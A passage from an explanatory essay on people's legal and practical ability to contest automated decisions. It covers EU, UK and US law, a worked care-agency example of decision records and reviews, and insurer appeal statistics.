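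Emre Bayamlıoğlu (2022) considers the right to contest the "backbone" of Article 22 of the GDPR. He sees it as a guarantee of fair procedure and argues that organisations should disclose as much as a person needs to contest a decision, which could be more than an explanation of the model. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban describe the right as "barely articulated" in the GDPR, which grants it without setting out how an organisation must handle a challenge.

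A person can have a right to challenge a decision without a right to an explanation, or the other way round. A bank customer can dispute a card payment without knowing how the payment system works, because she already knows she didn't make it. The care applicant knows whether she can get out of bed, but without an explanation she doesn't know that the model got this wrong. An agency could also explain its refusal perfectly and then ignore her reply.

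The CJEU has settled part of the dispute by finding a right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR and linking it to the right to contest. It did not say what an organisation must do once someone contests a decision, so Kaminski and Urban's criticism still holds.

Freiesleben and colleagues make a broader claim, that the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence they think can justify a reversal. This is an interpretation, and the case law supports some parts of it better than others:

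- For wrong data, the support is strong. The CJEU has confirmed that people may see their data and check it.
- For facts the model never considered, Freiesleben and colleagues rely on the right to express a point of view. This should let the care applicant submit her daughter's account, but the agency does not have to find it convincing.
- For predictive multiplicity, the support is weak. They appeal to recital 71, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to reduce errors. But the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure an organisation actually applied, and equally good models that a bank never used are not obviously part of that procedure.

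They also argue that common post-hoc explanations are not enough to comply with the GDPR. The CJEU seems more lenient. It suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed CK's result. Such a statement is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Freiesleben and colleagues showed cannot prove that the decision was wrong. An organisation might therefore satisfy Article 15(1)(h) without giving the person the evidence she needs to contest the decision successfully.

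### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations no longer need to rely on a contract, a law or consent for most automated decisions with significant effects, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Those limits would matter to the care applicant because her assessment is largely about her health.

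The Act's safeguards require the organisation to give the person information about such a decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so the rules would still apply to an agency whose caseworker approves every output without looking at it.

The Act does not expressly entitle her to see intermediate findings. She can ask for her personal data and for the correction of inaccuracies, which raises the same doubt about predicted values as in the EU. She can also obtain a human review, but the Act does not expressly require the organisation to run the model again after correcting a finding. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU decided the case after the UK had left the EU.

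### The United States

American credit law covers reasons and corrections in separate statutes. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough, but the lender does not have to explain how or why each factor counted against her.

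For the translator whose bank misread her statements, "no steady income" could be one of those reasons, and she would then learn of the false finding from the notice. The Act gives her no procedure for correcting it. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, she can dispute false information in a credit agency's file, and the agency must generally investigate within 30 days and correct or delete whatever is inaccurate or cannot be verified. That procedure doesn't cover a mistake the bank's own model made while reading her statements. Neither law requires the bank to reconsider the refusal after a correction, so she may have to apply again.

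California goes further for some automated decisions by businesses. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including lending, hiring and dismissal. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. If a person asks, the business must explain the logic of the technology and the outcome for that person. People can also opt out of such decisions, with several exceptions, including when the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

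California's privacy law is also unusually clear that inferences a business draws to build a profile of someone are personal information. The state's attorney general advised in 2022 that people may ask to see these inferences, including those the business generated itself. That advice is not a court ruling, but the right it describes comes close to a right to see a model's intermediate findings. The law also lets people ask a business to correct inaccurate personal information. The care applicant could not use any of these rights against a public agency, because the law covers only businesses.

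## What must an organisation provide for a challenge to succeed?

The law lets the organisation that made a decision set much of the procedure for challenging it. The care agency's first applicant would qualify if the agency corrected the model's false finding about getting out of bed. But she can get the finding corrected only if the agency tells her about it, accepts evidence against it and gives somebody the power to act on that evidence.

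*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 responses to a consultation on Australia's AI ethics framework. Most respondents wanted the procedures people already use against human decisions, such as internal complaints, ombudsmen and courts. They expected a person to learn of the decision, get an explanation and have a clear way to ask for a review. But none described in detail how the person would ask, and they did not agree on what a review should involve, so the care agency would have to decide both.

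### The refusal letter

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues showed 21 interviewees an invented letter from their own city accusing them of illegally renting out their homes to tourists. The researchers based the letter on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not yet put into use. The letter warned of a fine of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. A separate sheet listed the facts that had raised the risk score, such as "street code +3.87".

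All the interviewees wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and they could not learn this from the numbers. One asked whether the city was saying that the rental was illegal or only that it might be, and wanted "concrete reasoning" instead of numbers.

The care agency would make the same mistake if it wrote "getting up: 0.2". It could instead write that its model had concluded from the assessor's notes that she can probably get out of bed without help, and that the agency would have approved her if not for that conclusion. Her daughter would then know immediately what to answer. The agency should also say how to dispute the conclusion, by what date, and whom to telephone.

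### The record behind the decision

The letter can be short, but a reviewer needs a fuller record, which the agency has to save when it makes the decision. For this applicant it would contain the following:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | The assessor's notes, with the date and time of the visit |
| Findings, with the model's confidence | Getting up 0.2, washing 0.9, recent fall 0.7 |
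| Passage that seems to support the disputed finding | "Up and dressed when I arrived" |
| Model version | The version in use that day, with weights of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8 and a starting value of −2.0 |
| Threshold and result | Threshold 0.5, probability 0.44, refused |
| Human edits | A caseworker approved the refusal and changed no findings |

This model's findings are probabilities, so they also show how confident it was. If a model gives only a "no", the agency should save the model's confidence separately, because a reviewer would want to look harder at a "no" with 51% confidence than at one with 99%. Unless the developers built the model to quote its source, the agency may have to use a post-hoc method to find the passage. The passage is only a guide, so the reviewer should still read all the notes.

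The version matters because the agency may have replaced its model before it considers the challenge. Suppose the new version has a starting value of −3.0. With the corrected finding, the applicant's score would be −3.0 + 1.5 + 0.9 + 0.56 = −0.04, a probability of 0.49. The agency would refuse her again even though she had proved her point. It therefore has to keep the old version working and use it to recalculate her result.

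A record of human edits shows whose judgement the person challenging the decision is disputing. If a caseworker had lowered the finding from 0.6 to 0.2, the reviewer would need to ask the caseworker why. With a language model, the agency should also save everything staff typed into the prompt, since a caseworker's remark can act as a hint to the model.

### Disputing a finding and proving it false

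The agency could send the applicant a form that lists the three findings, with "true", "false" and "cannot tell" beside each and a space for anything the list leaves out. She could then mark the first finding false and attach a statement from her daughter.

Sarra (2020) argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that the right to contest means more than getting a human to intervene or objecting to the outcome in general. The form would help people be specific. But the agency should still accept a letter that says only "I can't manage alone", because its staff have the record and can work out which finding the writer disputes.

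The agency also needs a rule for inconclusive evidence. Only the daughter saw her mother being lifted out of bed, so a strict reviewer could decide that the applicant has proved nothing. Lyons and colleagues identify this reversed burden of proof as the key legal fault in Robodebt. Some interviewees in the holiday-rental study expected the most difficulty if the city accused them of renting out a home they had never rented, because it is hard to document something that didn't happen.

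A reasonable rule would require the applicant to give a credible reason for doubting a finding, and then require the agency to establish whether the finding is true. The agency chose to rely on a model's reading of the notes, and it can check the finding more easily than she can, for example by sending an assessor before she gets up. This rule would be harder to defend for facts only the applicant can document, such as her savings. The agency can fairly ask her for bank statements, as it would if a person had made the decision.

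### A reviewer who can reverse the decision

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends examining a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. An experienced caseworker with full authority to reverse a refusal may still lack capacity if she has only five minutes for each case. Yurrita and colleagues report that interviewees generally preferred a human reviewer to an algorithm. Many also wanted the reviewer to understand AI, and one did not want to deal with a "nameless bureaucrat".

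Human reviewers may defer to the model. The apartment-price experiments suggest that the reviewer should record her own view of the notes and the daughter's statement before she sees the model's finding. The agency could also include past cases with findings it knows to be false, without telling the reviewers, and count how many they catch.

Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, warns that human reviewers may introduce biases of their own. He argues that organisations should plan for challenges at every stage of a system's life instead of adding an appeal at the end.

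Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan similarly argue that professionals should be able to question and correct a system while using it. One interviewee in the holiday-rental study likewise wanted city employees to contest the system's output before sending anyone a letter.

Exposed findings make such a check fairly easy. Before each refusal, the agency's software can set one finding at a time to 1 and see whether the result changes. For this applicant, only the finding about getting up would change it, so a caseworker could telephone the daughter and ask about that, and the agency might then never send the refusal.

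### Rerun the model or decide afresh?

Suppose the agency did send it, and the reviewer accepts the daughter's account. The agency can either correct the value and rerun the model, or have the reviewer decide the whole case afresh. Lyons and colleagues point out that an organisation that chooses a fresh decision must also choose the rules for making it, and whether the reviewer may rely on the information the algorithm used.

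Rerunning the model is quick, uses the same weights for everyone and lets the applicant check the arithmetic. But the agency first has to test whether corrections improve the model's decisions, since correcting a real error can make the result worse. A reviewer who decides afresh can consider everything in the file, but another reviewer might reach a different result from the same evidence, a problem the National Australia Bank raised in its response to the Australian consultation.

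The agency could combine the two methods by approving the applicant if the corrected result is favourable and otherwise having the reviewer decide afresh. It would then approve some people whom a full review would have refused. For home care that seems the less harmful mistake, because a person wrongly refused may be unable to get out of bed, while a wrong approval costs money until the next assessment. A fraud investigator or a hospital might reasonably choose differently.

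Some evidence concerns facts that the model has no concept for. Suppose the daughter is about to move abroad, so her mother will be living alone. The reviewer should leave the value for washing as it is, decide the case herself and write down why living alone matters. Raising the value until the model approves the mother would put a false finding in the file and conceal the real reason. If reviewers keep deciding challenges on the same fact, the developers should add it to the model's list of concepts.

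### The reply, the remedy and other people's cases

The agency's reply should address the finding the applicant disputed. The agency can write that it accepted her daughter's account, corrected the finding about getting up, recalculated the result and approved her care. If it had rejected the account, it would need to explain why and tell her where she could appeal next.

Approval does not make up for the weeks she went without care. The agency could repay what her family spent on a private carer in the meantime. It also has to correct her file, or next year's assessment may start from the same false finding. A few interviewees in the holiday-rental study wanted compensation for the time they would spend correcting a false accusation, because they did not consider it their job to fix the system's mistakes.

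The agency should then look for other people with the same problem. Its model may have learned to treat "up and dressed when I arrived" as a sign that someone gets up without help. The agency can search its saved records for refusals with a similar note and a low value for getting up. Suppose it finds 60, and changing that value to 1 would reverse 25 of them. A caseworker should contact those 25 people first. The agency shouldn't approve them automatically, because some of them may well get up by themselves.

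If nobody makes this search, a successful challenge helps only the person who brought it. During Robodebt, a tribunal overturned individual debts because of faults in the system itself, but the government kept using the system. Lyons and colleagues also cite the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, which found that some governments had used the existence of an appeals process to argue against reform.

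### How many people appeal, and how often do they win?

Medicare Advantage insurers in the United States must report what happens when they refuse to approve treatment in advance. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, the insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, but the insurers fully or partly reversed most of the ones that were appealed.

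The results vary by type of care. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined how 19 insurers handled requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The American Hospital Association summarised the inspector general's findings on two other kinds of care. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) adds figures from 2025 for the largest insurers, including those that run Medicaid plans for people on low incomes or sell individual policies on the federal marketplace.

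| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, 2024 | not reported | 43% |
| Long-term care hospitals, 2024 | not reported | 36% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, 2025 | not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers, 2025 | not reported | 47% |
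| Federal marketplace, largest insurers, 2025 | not reported | 43% |

The 2025 Medicare Advantage figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so comparing it with the 2024 figure does not show whether the success rate fell. The table includes denials by people as well as by software. HHS OIG found that appeals reversed 97% of the nursing-facility denials issued by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that uses nH Predict, but the finding does not show what part the tool played in those denials.

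In the lawsuit over nH Predict, the estimated share of patients who appealed is much lower, at about 0.2%. The two figures need not conflict, because the inspector general counted refused admissions, while the lawsuit is largely about insurers ending stays too soon.

People may also give up because they cannot find out how to appeal. Lyons and colleagues describe an older survey of 519 social media users about content moderation. Of these users, 230 had appealed. Many of them had trouble with the process, and some never received a reply. Another 245 had chosen not to appeal, some because they did not know how or did not expect an answer, according to an earlier paper by Lyons and colleagues.

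### Why the success rate is not the error rate

Like the 90% figure in the nH Predict lawsuit, the 80.7% success rate is not an error rate for all denials. Suppose every successful appeal corrected a mistake and every unsuccessful one deserved to fail. The appeals would then have revealed mistakes in

0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 0.09

or about 9% of the denials. Nobody reconsidered the 88.5% that went unchallenged. If they were all correct, the overall error rate would be 9%, and if they were all wrong, it would be 98%.

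People with strong evidence are more likely to appeal, so the true rate is probably below 80.7%. But some people with equally good evidence may be too ill to appeal or may not know that they can. Some of the reversed decisions may also have been right on the file the insurer had, because, as KFF notes, the first request may have lacked a document needed to justify the treatment.

An organisation can estimate its error rate much better by checking a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. Suppose the care agency refuses 1,000 people, 100 appeal and 80 win. Its staff re-examine 100 of the other 900 refusals, chosen at random, and find that 10 were wrong. This suggests about 90 mistakes among the 900. Together with the 80 successful appeals, that makes about 170 wrong refusals out of 1,000, or 17%, even though 80% of appeals succeeded.

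A random sample would also reveal mistakes that affect people who rarely complain, and wrong approvals if the agency samples those decisions too.

### Gaming the exposed steps

If applicants learn that help with getting out of bed carries the largest weight, some may falsely claim to need it. But this information also helps honest applicants who may not have thought to mention that they need such help. The risk of false claims is greatest if the agency accepts them without checking. Where one finding decides a case, the agency can ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a physiotherapist's report or an early-morning visit, and it can spot-check the other cases.

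Secrecy is easier to justify in fraud detection, because a city that published every sign of an illegal rental would help landlords hide those signs. The city could still show an accused owner the evidence about her own home, such as an advertisement. Most of the people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed cared more about such evidence than about how the algorithm worked.

### Cost and volume

One group responding to the Australian consultation worried that a flurry of objections would block decision-making, and the software company Adobe thought internal reviews could burden small businesses. Both concerns are reasonable. If the care agency refuses 3,000 people a year, 12% of them appeal and each review takes three hours, it needs 1,080 hours of staff time, or about two-thirds of one employee's working year. If everyone it refused appealed, it would need 9,000 hours, or five or six employees.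 An agency that automates decisions to save money should subtract the cost of this staff time from the expected savings.

Some challenges don't need a full review. When the evidence is clear, such as a hospital record of a fall, staff can quickly correct the finding and rerun the model. According to Lyons and colleagues, Almada suggested that an algorithm run by a trusted third party could review some decisions automatically. The algorithm could check whether the organisation had followed its own rules, but it could not judge whether the daughter's account was believable.

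Yurrita and colleagues recognise that public bodies may not have enough staff to give people the hearing they want. They suggest tools to support reviewers, but argue that if people still cannot contest decisions meaningfully, the organisation may have to stop using the AI system. This standard is demanding, but without it an agency could save money by automating its decisions while the people it wrongly refused suffer the consequences.

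### Unequal ability to appeal

Better procedures may mainly help people who are already good at dealing with officials. All the interviewees in the holiday-rental study had at least a bachelor's degree, and many still wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. A few admitted they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview. Applicants who are ill, exhausted or unfamiliar with the language would probably need more help.

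The agency can let relatives, advice workers and lawyers bring a challenge on an applicant's behalf, and accept challenges by telephone. It can also let people with the same complaint act together. The interviewees thought a group would be better placed than one person to challenge the algorithm itself, partly because members could compare cases and notice repeated errors.

Some reviews should happen without anyone asking for them. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and marketplace plans have no such automatic medical review. According to KFF, the inspector general suggested that this may encourage Medicare Advantage insurers to examine first appeals more carefully, which could help explain why more of them succeed. But the patient still has to file the first appeal. The care agency's check before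 each refusal would also protect people who would never appeal.

### When a supplier holds the record

Many organisations buy their models from another company, which may hold the information a reviewer needs. One interviewee in the holiday-rental study said the company should correct the system, but the city should remain responsible to its citizens, who may not know the company exists. Likewise, the care agency shouldn't tell the applicant to take her complaint to its supplier.

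Before buying the model, the agency has to secure access to it and its records. The contract should require the supplier to save the findings and model version for every decision, hand over the record by a fixed deadline (to an independent reviewer if it contains trade secrets), and rerun the original model with corrected values. It should also cover what happens if the supplier shuts down or withdraws the model. If nobody can run the version that refused the applicant, a person will have to decide her case again and will need the agency's own copy of the assessor's notes.
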